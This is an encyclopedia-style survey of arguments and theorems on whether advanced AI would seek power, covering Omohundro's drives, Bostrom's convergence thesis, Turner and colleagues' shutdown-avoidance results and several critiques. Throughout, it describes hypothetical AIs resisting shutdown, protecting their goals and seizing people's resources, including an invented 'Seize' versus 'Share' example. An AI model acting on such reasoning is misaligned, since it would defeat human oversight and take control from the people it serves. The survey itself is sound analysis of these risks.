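# Candidate terminal goals for advanced AI and whether they lead to power-seeking

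## Terminal goals, means and power

A terminal goal, also called a final goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a terminal goal. An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle have any of many terminal goals, from making paperclips to keeping people in charge of their own affairs. Some researchers expect most of these goals to lead to power-seeking. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power, whether as a means or as an end. The worry is that an AI could take over resources and decisions that people would otherwise control, even though nobody gave it a goal that mentions control.

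The argument took its present form in the late 2000s and is still disputed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in it but doubts how much it predicts. His reason is that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goal.

An AI can be said to have goals or preferences without having an inner life. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, notes that readers can treat these words as metaphors. A system that can carry out complex plans to maximise an objective will act as if it had goals, which is enough for his arguments.

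### Ends and means

An instrumental goal is worth pursuing only while it leads to something else that is wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket and buy some. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, they take the keys out again, because the keys no longer help them get chocolate.

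The essay also contains a small model of a decision. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it, and the agent's terminal goals are in that function. The agent's beliefs give each outcome a probability for each possible action. The expected utility of an action *a* is then the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of utility times probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*)

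Suppose an agent's sister has pneumonia, and the agent assigns utility 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. These are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug, so the agent gives it to her, although its utility function does not include penicillin. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would withhold the drug, but its terminal goal would not change. Similarly, an AI that seeks power purely as a means has no reason to seek it where power stops helping, whereas an AI that wants power for its own sake would still seek it.

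### Any goal, but similar means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a very intelligent machine need not outgrow a goal as trivial as making paperclips. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any degree of intelligence "could in principle" go together with almost any final goal. He gives the examples of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever.

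Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He takes no stand on whether a brilliant AI whose goal is to count grains of sand would be rational in a fuller sense. He argues that even if some moral facts motivate anyone who properly understands them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. He allows some minor limits, since a very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals developers will produce or how hard it would be to give an AI a chosen goal.

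Even if goals can vary this freely, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that we can partly predict what an unfamiliar AI will do. He claims that several instrumental values make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares an AI that makes paperclips, one that makes diamonds and one that keeps a single button pressed for as long as possible. Diamonds, unlike paperclips, may contain no iron, but making either takes matter and energy. The button-presser needs matter and energy too, to build a fortress around its button and make repairs.

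Bostrom's sentence goes from the claim that certain means would help agents achieve their goals to the claim that agents will pursue those means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes these claims from each other and from the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of catastrophe. The arguments for the means on Bostrom's list, and on the older list he started from, mostly support the first claim.

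### The drives and the convergent means

The older list comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, describes several "drives", by which he means "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk on the paper he illustrated them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess:

- The robot has reason to improve itself, because a faster algorithm or a better way of learning raises its performance from then on. A careless change could damage its goals, so it also has reason to study its own workings first.
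- It has reason to make its goals explicit and its choices consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never reaching anywhere it likes better.
- It has reason to protect its utility function, since a future robot with other goals would do other things. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the case of someone who tries to make the robot play checkers as well. The robot resists, because it would then play less chess.
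- It has reason to guard the way it measures success. If it counted its wins in a memory register and a subprogram could simply raise the number, it might stop playing. Omohundro thinks this danger disappears when the goal refers to chess games in the world and leaves the register out.
- It has reason to protect itself, because a robot that someone has switched off plays no chess.
- It has reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, which help with almost any goal, and, as Omohundro adds in the paper's abstract, to use them efficiently.

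Omohundro concludes that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal. But agents may not always preserve their goals or seek resources. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its own utility function and show this to its rivals to deter attacks. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would not seek more.

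Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one keeps people out of trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals. His own list has five instrumental goals, and he qualifies each one.

| Means | Why it helps | Where the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can act for its goal later | Software that can copy itself has little need of any particular body |
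| Goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goals) | A future self with the same goals will work towards them | A change of goals may win the trust of others, or save storage |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Knowledge costs time and effort, and an adviser may already have it |
| Technological perfection | Better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent wants | Development may cost more than it returns |
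| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy can serve almost any project | Rivals may already hold the resources, or the agent may lack cheap ways to collect them |

Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about rationality. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove as many of its inconsistencies as its resources allow, because an adversary could exploit any that remain. For example, a bookmaker can offer an agent with incoherent beliefs a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom replies that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that declines to bet, loses little by leaving some incoherence. This seems right, and if so, the case for consistency depends more on the agent's surroundings than the case for acquiring resources does.

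Bostrom makes the strongest claim about resources. He argues that once an AI can build probes that copy themselves, it can settle a large part of the observable universe by launching just one. Even an AI that cared only about a small region around its home planet could use distant matter to build defences, and computers to work out how best to run the region. He also warns against relying on an AI's good behaviour while cooperation happens to serve its goal. An AI built to calculate pi might promote human welfare for years, but it would turn against people as soon as it expected that destroying them would let it calculate more decimals. These arguments concern idealised agents, most of them with abilities far beyond any human's, and Bostrom grants that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the arguments in ways that nobody fully understands.

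### Three senses of power

The claim that an AI would seek power means different things depending on what "power" means. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes three senses.

Resource control power, the sense of power that matters most for takeover, is the ability to allocate, withhold and direct things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. The President of the United States and the Federal Reserve both have a great deal of it. Controlling all the iron on Earth would count, but controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not, even if the moon were useful for some project, because humanity's fate does not depend on it.

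Goal robust power is an agent's ability to achieve one fixed goal under changing circumstances. A chess player who controls the centre of the board is prepared for many replies she cannot yet foresee. A traveller with money for a taxi can still reach the airport if the bus breaks down. The sources of this power vary with the goal and the agent's other abilities. Money does little for someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car does not help someone who cannot drive get to work on time.

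Goal-agnostic power is usefulness for many possible goals, as judged by an observer who does not know which goal the agent has. It is closest to the broad definition of power given above and to the one used in the formal theorems about randomly chosen goals.

A person can have power in one sense and lack it in another. The presidency brings enormous control over resources, yet it would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid reporters. A mathematician devoted to proving theorems would cross the street for 10 million dollars, but might well refuse to spend half her life getting rich. Levinstein and Rushing argue that any capable agent with a distant goal will seek robustness, but that this alone doesn't tell us whether it will seek control of what people need. An AI built to calculate pi might decide that the most robust plan is to keep a healthy economy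 producing computer chips and let others control the factories. Or it might need so much of some raw material that none is left for anyone else. Their personal estimate of the probability that an advanced AI pursues power in a way that threatens humanity's existence is 25 per cent.

### Goals that refer to the agent

It also matters whether a goal refers to the agent that has it. Philosophers make the same distinction between reasons for action. Following Thomas Nagel, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains it with a phone call that would cheer up a friend. If the caller's reason is that the call will make *someone* happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and calling a stranger who would enjoy it as much would do equally well. If it matters that the person is *the caller's own* friend, the reason is agent-relative, because a full statement of it has to refer to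 the caller. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, applied them to whole moral theories. Utilitarianism gives all agents the common aim of promoting welfare, no matter whose it is, while egoism gives each agent a different aim.

The same division applies to an AI's goals. Under an agent-neutral goal, an outcome has the same value no matter which agent brings it about or benefits from it. Examples are "that there be as many paperclips as possible" and maximising the world's total capacity to predict and control events, whoever holds that capacity. If a second machine could make more paperclips from the same steel, a paperclip maximiser would have reason to give it the steel, and even its own parts if that helped. An agent-relative goal refers to the agent itself, as in "that I have control". Two AIs with that goal are rivals, even though their goals are worded identically, because "I"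 refers to a different machine in each case.

An AI with an agent-neutral goal will still favour its own power as a means whenever it expects to use resources for that goal better than anyone else would.

### An example with three plans

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates. An AI and the human population each have some capacity to predict and control events, measured in arbitrary units. The AI chooses among three plans: "Share", "Seize" and "Hand over".

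| Plan and result | People's capacity | AI's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 50 | 50 |
| Seize, with success | 0 | 90 |
| Seize, with failure | 60 | 0 |
| Hand over | 60 | 0 |

Under "Share", both sides keep what they have. If the AI succeeds in a seizure, it keeps its own resources and takes the people's, which yield it only 40 units after the struggle, bringing its total to 90. Under "Hand over", the AI gives up everything, and people gain 10 units from what it held. A failed seizure has the same result for both sides as handing over.

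Now suppose the AI is a paperclip maximiser whose output grows with its capacity, and the seizure is certain to succeed. The AI compares its output at 90, 50 and 0 units of capacity and chooses "Seize". The rate of growth does not change this choice. If output equals capacity, the AI compares 90 paperclips with 50, and if output equals the square root of capacity, it compares about 9.5 with about 7.1. The 50 units that people lose do not affect its choice, because its goal gives weight only to paperclips.

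Other terminal goals rank the same plans differently. To see how, one can put the same questions to each goal:

- Whose power does the goal favour? It might be the AI's, or people's, or that of whoever would use it best.
- Is power a means to the goal or part of the goal itself? For the paperclip maximiser it is only a means, so a plan that gave it less power and more paperclips would suit it better.
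- Can an agent satisfy the goal? A maximiser always has a use for more. An agent with a bounded goal, meaning one that it can fully achieve, gains little or nothing from further resources.
- When does the goal favour takeover? The answer may depend on the odds of success, on what a struggle would destroy, and on what the AI would have without one.

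## Theorems on goals chosen at random

The paperclip maximiser in the three-plan example seizes power because more capacity lets it make more paperclips. To reason about an AI whose goal is unknown, several researchers have treated the goal as arbitrary and tried to prove that most goals favour gaining or keeping power. The main disagreement about these theorems is how far they apply to real AI systems.

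### Measuring power over many goals

Most of the theorems use a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it. The model has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function R represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value and a reward two steps away for 0.81. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total of discounted rewards.

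Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the power of a state by how well an agent that starts there could do, on average, across many goals. They write this quantity in capitals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here *s* is the state, and V(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R earns from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen probability distribution. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. POWER is thus a version of what Levinstein and Rushing call goal-agnostic power. It differs from empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes,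 without reference to goals.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left takes it to a junction that leads to one end state, and going right takes it to a junction where it can choose among three. Once in an end state, the agent stays there and receives that state's reward at every step. Each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and all other states have a reward of 0.

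On the left the agent can reach only one end state, so its expected reward is 1/2 per step. On the right it can choose the best of three, which raises the expected reward to 3/4, because the highest of *n* such draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1). The formula therefore gives the left junction a POWER of exactly 1/2 and the right junction exactly 3/4, whatever the discount rate. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so an agent with a random goal of this kind goes right with probability 3/4.

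A move that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which moving north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and moving north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Moving north-east is still optimal with probability 2/3, because going north is a detour for most goals. Any theorem that optimal agents tend to seek POWER therefore needs conditions on the environment.

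### What "most goals" means

The example relies on one probability distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues avoid this with a symmetry argument. If a reward function makes the end state on the left the best of the four, swapping its reward with that of any end state on the right makes going right better for the agent. There are three such swaps, and each produces a different reward function, so every goal for which going left is better has three counterparts for which going right is better. If the four rewards all differ, there are 24 ways to assign them to the end states. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18.

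The set of all such reassignments is the orbit of a reward function. Turner and colleagues say that "most" goals favour one option over another when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first option as the second. They compare this to a vote, which needs no probability distribution but counts every member of the orbit equally. For example, swapping the rewards for tea and a kitchen fire turns a reward function that favours making tea into one that favours fires. The two count equally, although hardly anyone would give a robot the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

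The argument requires the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller set. If the copy is exact at every step, the result holds at any discount rate, but few environments are that regular. A more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, where only the long-run outcome matters. Such agents tend not to end up in any given resting state if they could reach several others.

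The theorems apply to shutdown because models often represent it as a single state with no way out, so under most reward functions an agent of this kind avoids it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In one position, going left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that look nothing like the game's usual score.

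The result depends on how much the agent values future rewards. When γ is 0, the agent looks only one step ahead. If the two junctions in the four-state example also had random rewards, such an agent would compare only those rewards and be equally likely to go left or right, however many end states lay beyond each junction.

The agent also does not value having options for its own sake. In the example, it goes right, settles in one end state and gives up the other two. Keeping options open can also be harmless or even good for others. Turner and colleagues note that an optimal robot would tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they do not claim to know when POWER-seeking policies take power from others.

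### Agents that do not optimise

Trained systems rarely behave optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument does not require optimal behaviour. They consider any decision procedure that has an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if, for every setting that makes A more likely, *n* rearrangements of that setting make B more likely. The rearranged settings must all be permissible and different from one another. If the procedure is retargetable, at least *n* times as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A. In the four-state example, with A as the left branch and B as the right, *n* is 3.

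Many procedures meet this condition. One draws a few options at random and takes the best. Another, satisficing, picks at random among all options above some threshold. Even an agent that minimises its utility function meets the condition, because this is the same as maximising the function's negative. An agent that picks A whatever its setting does not meet the condition.

"Most" can be a weak claim in these theorems. Turner and Tadepalli give a satisficer three outcomes in Pac-Man: a cherry, an apple and death. The outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the satisficer's threshold is 3. It always survives when death has utility 0. In the other four of the six orders, it is as likely to die as to survive. The theorem still holds because no order makes death more likely than survival, but few people would say this agent is strongly inclined to survive.

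The result also depends on whether one counts actions or final outcomes. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins with five possible actions. If every action except climbing down a ladder is fatal, a procedure that is retargetable over actions tends to pick one of the other four and die. Agents that choose based on the game's final outcome tend to climb down, because survival leads to many more outcomes.

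Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. The well-known DQN algorithm cannot learn to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the game's items will make it leave. A hypothetical better algorithm can explore three more rooms, with a key in the first room and a sword outside it. The agent it trains stays in the first room if the key is worth more, but leaves to fetch the sword if the two values are swapped. From cases like this they speculate that sufficiently advanced training will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world. They add that their theorem gives no cause for concern about an AI that is aligned with human interests, or about one that is not retargetable.

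### Goals that fit the training

Developers do not pick an AI's goal at random, and training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to allow for this by defining the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. They illustrate it with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were therefore both compatible with training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

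Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from this set, with every member equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. The proof has three steps:

- Suppose shutting down is optimal under some goal. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any state that the agent could keep revisiting.
- Swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of one such state. The agent would visit the shutdown state only once, but it can collect the high reward repeatedly by staying on. If it cares enough about the future, it now does better to avoid shutdown.
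- The agent encountered neither state in training, so the swap changes none of its training rewards, and the new goal fits the training as well as the old one did.

If the swap works for *n* different states, the share of compatible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is *n*/(*n* + 1). That is three-quarters for three states and ten-elevenths for ten.

Some of the model's assumptions favour staying on. Rewards are never negative, so continuing cannot reduce the agent's total reward. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the model of Turner and colleagues it receives the reward for an end state at every step.

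The assumption of a random draw matters more, because it implies that we can learn nothing from training about how the agent will value situations it has not met. The CoinRun agent learned an unintended goal, but in new levels it kept heading for the place where the coin had always been during training. If real training carries over to new situations this regularly, *n*/(*n* + 1) is not a probability we should expect to observe.

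### Regions an AI does not care about

An earlier model needs no random goals at all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions and give an AI a utility function that adds up the value it places on each. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the work as a study of strategies that help with most possible ends. At every step the AI moves resources between regions. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns at least what the AI puts into a region and sometimes more. The paper has three theorems:

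- An AI that is indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there.
- If the extra resources would do some good elsewhere by the AI's lights, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region in some way.
- If the AI does care about the region, but only up to some limit, it still extracts resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate these theorems with a toy universe made of bits. A 1 is an unspent bit, a 0 is a spent one and an X is a disordered one. The AI gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and uses a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with each region weighted differently. Suppose people live in a region of ten 1s with a weight of 0.2, and another region has ten 0s and a weight of 1. If the AI turns all the people's 1s into Xs, it loses 2 points but gains enough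 energy to turn the other region's 0s into 1s, which adds 10 points. It therefore does so, even though it gives the people's region some weight.

The result depends on the weights, and other weights would reverse it. If the AI valued the people's region most, it would have reason to bring energy there from everywhere else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that people would probably still dislike the outcome, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the AI's. That may be true, but it is an extra premise that does not follow from the theorems. A commenter on *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, a LessWrong post about the paper, asked how sensitive the result is to changes in the toy model, but expected instrumental convergence to appear across a wide class of such models.

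The four results need different assumptions:

| Result | Goals | Division of outcomes | Optimal choice | Concern for the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Every member of an orbit counts equally | The larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller | Required | Any discount rate if the copy is exact; otherwise the agent maximises long-run average reward |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Every member of an orbit counts equally | Several rearrangements lead from one set to the other | Not required, but the procedure must be retargetable | Depends on the procedure |
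| Krakovna and Kramar | Every goal that fits the training is equally likely | Shutdown is one state, and the agent can revisit several others | Required, for the learned goal | High |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The AI gives the region little or no weight | Separate regions, whose values add up | Required | All steps count equally, up to a final one |

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

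Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that results like these give little support to the claim that AI systems will pursue power to the point of catastrophe. He discusses the models of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner and colleagues in detail. Turner and colleagues' model is mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown is most dangerous if an AI is already doing something that people need to stop, and the theorem does not show that it will be. The formal definition of POWER even allows an agent to seek POWER by shutting down, because the shutdown state has the most POWER if the distribution over goals puts all its weight on reaching that state.

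Thorstad also asks why rearranged goals should matter. An agent acting on its own goal gains nothing by considering how many rearrangements of that goal would favour some other action. The count could help an outside observer, but only if the designers might easily have produced the rearranged goals by mistake. Thorstad's example is someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Only a quarter of the ways to assign four different values to these actions put helping first, but that doesn't mean a person with ordinary morals has a three-in-four chance of harming her.

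Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on evidence about how hard the design problem is, and the size of the orbit adds little to that evidence.

Thorstad also objects that the models are meant to represent an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, yet are too crude to capture how a person thinks. He points out that AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. A defender of the theorems can cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and reply that an AI might understand morality perfectly well without being moved by it. Thorstad accepts that this is possible, but wants an argument that it will happen.

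### Dividing up the outcomes

Thorstad's most original objection is to how the models divide up outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most goals favour entering it.

The same thing happens in the four-state example if one splits the left end state into nine, one for each number of sheep the agent might settle on. The best end state is then on the left in 9 cases out of 12, so an agent with a random goal goes left with probability 3/4, up from 1/4.

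Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Defenders of the theorem might say that a sensible agent would value all the states in Dreamland similarly because it would see that they are much alike. But then the number of states no longer predicts the agent's choice, and the argument about shutdown has no basis either. Or defenders might accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could solve the problem by providing a Dreamland.

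The first answer seems better. Every state in Dreamland contains no new paperclips, so adding more states would not attract a paperclip maximiser. It avoids both Dreamland and shutdown because it could not make paperclips in either. That reason comes from its particular goal, not from a count of how many goals would favour staying active.

The result in the three-plan example depends just as much on how one divides the outcomes. Assume that a seizure is certain to succeed and that the AI's goal gives each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. If each plan counts as one outcome, "Share", "Seize" and "Hand over" are each best for a third of goals. Suppose instead that an AI can choose among as many end states as it has units of capacity, that handing over leads to only one end state, and that no two plans lead to the same one. "Seize" then has 90 possible end states, "Share" has 50 and "Hand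 over" has 1, so "Seize" is best for about 64 per cent of goals (90 out of 141).

Even so, an agent with a random goal gains very little from the extra choice. The best of 90 random values averages 0.99, and the best of 50 averages 0.98. If the seizure had a 10 per cent chance of failing and leaving the AI with the single end state of "Hand over", seizing power would be the better option for only about one random goal in eight. A paperclip maximiser whose output equals its capacity would still seize power, since it could expect 81 paperclips instead of 50. Such random goals are easy to satisfy, so they are a poor model of an AI that can always use more capacity.

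### Turner's later reservations

Turner has become critical of some uses of this work. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli cites his argument that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximise reward. Rewards change a network during training, but the trained network may not pursue them in new situations. He has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He prefers the paper on retargetability because it might apply to realistic agents and training methods.

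Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* goes further and describes the field of AI alignment as "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas". It mainly criticizes a related set of counting arguments for the claim that training is likely to produce deceptive AIs. Turner still worries that people will build language models into agents and set them to work on large projects, and that opaque automated systems and their owners will accumulate power. He sees no good evidence that language models will threaten humanity's existence without someone directing them towards a large-scale task.

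Tarsney holds that results can give the instrumental convergence thesis only limited support if they depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment. He and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow have instead used decision theory to study the question.

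## When useful power is worth seeking

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects Bostrom's inference that an AI is likely to pursue something because it would help the AI achieve its goals. He offers himself as a counterexample. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to earn it, and he might well fail.

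Thorstad states the three claims at issue as follows:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: these agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

Gallow finds Goal Realization plausible for some of the means on Bostrom's list, though some definitions of those means make it trivially true. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then power is bound to be useful. But free birthday candles are useful too, and nobody predicts that AIs will hoard them, so being useful in this sense isn't enough to show that AIs will seek power.

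### From useful to worth pursuing

Whether an agent has reason to pursue something depends on what the attempt requires, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails and what else the agent could do. Gallow warns that talk of an AI's "incentives" obscures these factors. The word can mean that the AI would benefit from having power, or that trying to get power is its best option. People often argue only that an AI would benefit from power, then predict that it will try to get it.

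An agent may pass up useful power because of its other goals. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts that an AI will pursue power has to assume that nothing else it cares about outweighs the gain, and that it pursues goals roughly as decision theory describes. Thorstad notes that the second assumption may not be obvious.

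Some people reply that gaining power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent AI than for us. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we cannot know that the downsides will be small without knowing what the AI wants. This seems right if the AI dislikes stealing, since greater intelligence need not remove that dislike. It is less convincing about time, because an AI that can do a year's work in a day gives up less of its other work to gain power, whatever that other work is.

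Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and doubts that they can support the claim of dangerous convergence.

### Gallow's model of random desires

Gallow then tests Goal Pursuit directly. He imagines a perfectly rational AI called Sia and asks what it would choose if its desires were a random draw from all possible desires. Sia's utility function gives a value to each possible world, meaning each way things might turn out. The random draw meets three conditions:

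- Every world has the same expected value.
- A world's value is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it.
- The value of one world gives no information about the value of any other.

Sia picks the option with the highest expected utility. Gallow mostly assumes that a description of a world includes what Sia chose, so two different options never lead to the same world.

It follows that for any two options A and B in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, even if A gains resources and B gives them away. However, Gallow finds three biases when there are three or more options, or several choices in a row.

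Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Here Gallow also assumes that the values of worlds follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve. Under a random goal, a sure outcome may be very good or very bad, while a gamble averages over several outcomes and so tends to fall nearer the middle. The spread of an option's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for a sure outcome and about 0.71 for a coin flip between two worlds. If Sia has one sure option and two coin flips, the sure option is best for about 37 per cent of random goals and each coin flip for about 32 per cent.

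Sia also tends to choose options that allow more choices later. Suppose it sees five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If the prizes' values come from the same distribution, Sia waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because the first prize is the best of the five only a fifth of the time. Sia shows a similar bias whether it commits to a plan at the start or decides each day while allowing for what it will want later.

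Finally, Sia tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between *a* and *b*, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. Changing its desires leads to one possible world, while keeping them lets it pick the better of two. If the values of all three worlds are drawn from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow expects the same tendency in many other decisions, though not all. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute the general principle that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

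Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources, the other four items on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, since Sia cannot foresee what it would choose once it was smarter. A bias towards more choices is also different from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to end the game safely.

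These biases can also make one outcome more likely than another while both remain unlikely. If someone asks Gallow for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be unlikely to exterminate humanity. Gallow also isn't sure that the biases favor extermination, because Sia may have to make more choices in a world with other agents than in an empty one.

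The model's main weakness is its assumption that each world's value is independent of every other's. A paperclip maximiser values a world with a million paperclips almost exactly as much as one with a million and one. Resources are useful to it because its goal has this regular pattern and they let it make many more paperclips. Goals with such a pattern are vanishingly rare in Gallow's model. His results therefore show that complete ignorance about an AI's desires gives little reason to expect it to seek resources, but they are much less informative about AIs whose goals have a simple pattern. Gallow concludes that researchers need to find out what desires, if any, future AIs are likely to have.

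### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney also starts from random goals, but doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. He assumes only that every rearrangement of utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

He represents a decision as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a finite set of outcomes. Once an agent picks a strategy, each outcome has a certain probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways:

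| Relation | When position X gives more power than position Y | A random agent's choice between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and at least one more | More likely to choose X |
| Interiority | X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion | X meets the inclusion condition once one relabels the outcomes | At least as likely to choose X as Y |
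| Permuted interiority | X meets the interiority condition once one relabels the outcomes | More likely to choose X |

Tarsney uses these relations to defend some of the items Gallow leaves out. A destroyed agent can influence nothing, so only one lottery remains. If the agent survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others to choose from. Free information cannot narrow an agent's range of lotteries either, because the agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending that range in every direction. If a position does extend it in every direction, almost any random agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

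Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because they divide up outcomes differently. If outcomes are defined partly by what the agent chose, as Gallow's are, being destroyed and surviving to do nothing are different outcomes, and a random goal might favour either. Inclusion then never holds between the results of two different choices. Tarsney accepts that inclusion and interiority rarely if ever hold exactly in practice, since almost every action rules something out, but he defends them as idealisations, like the assumption that information is free.

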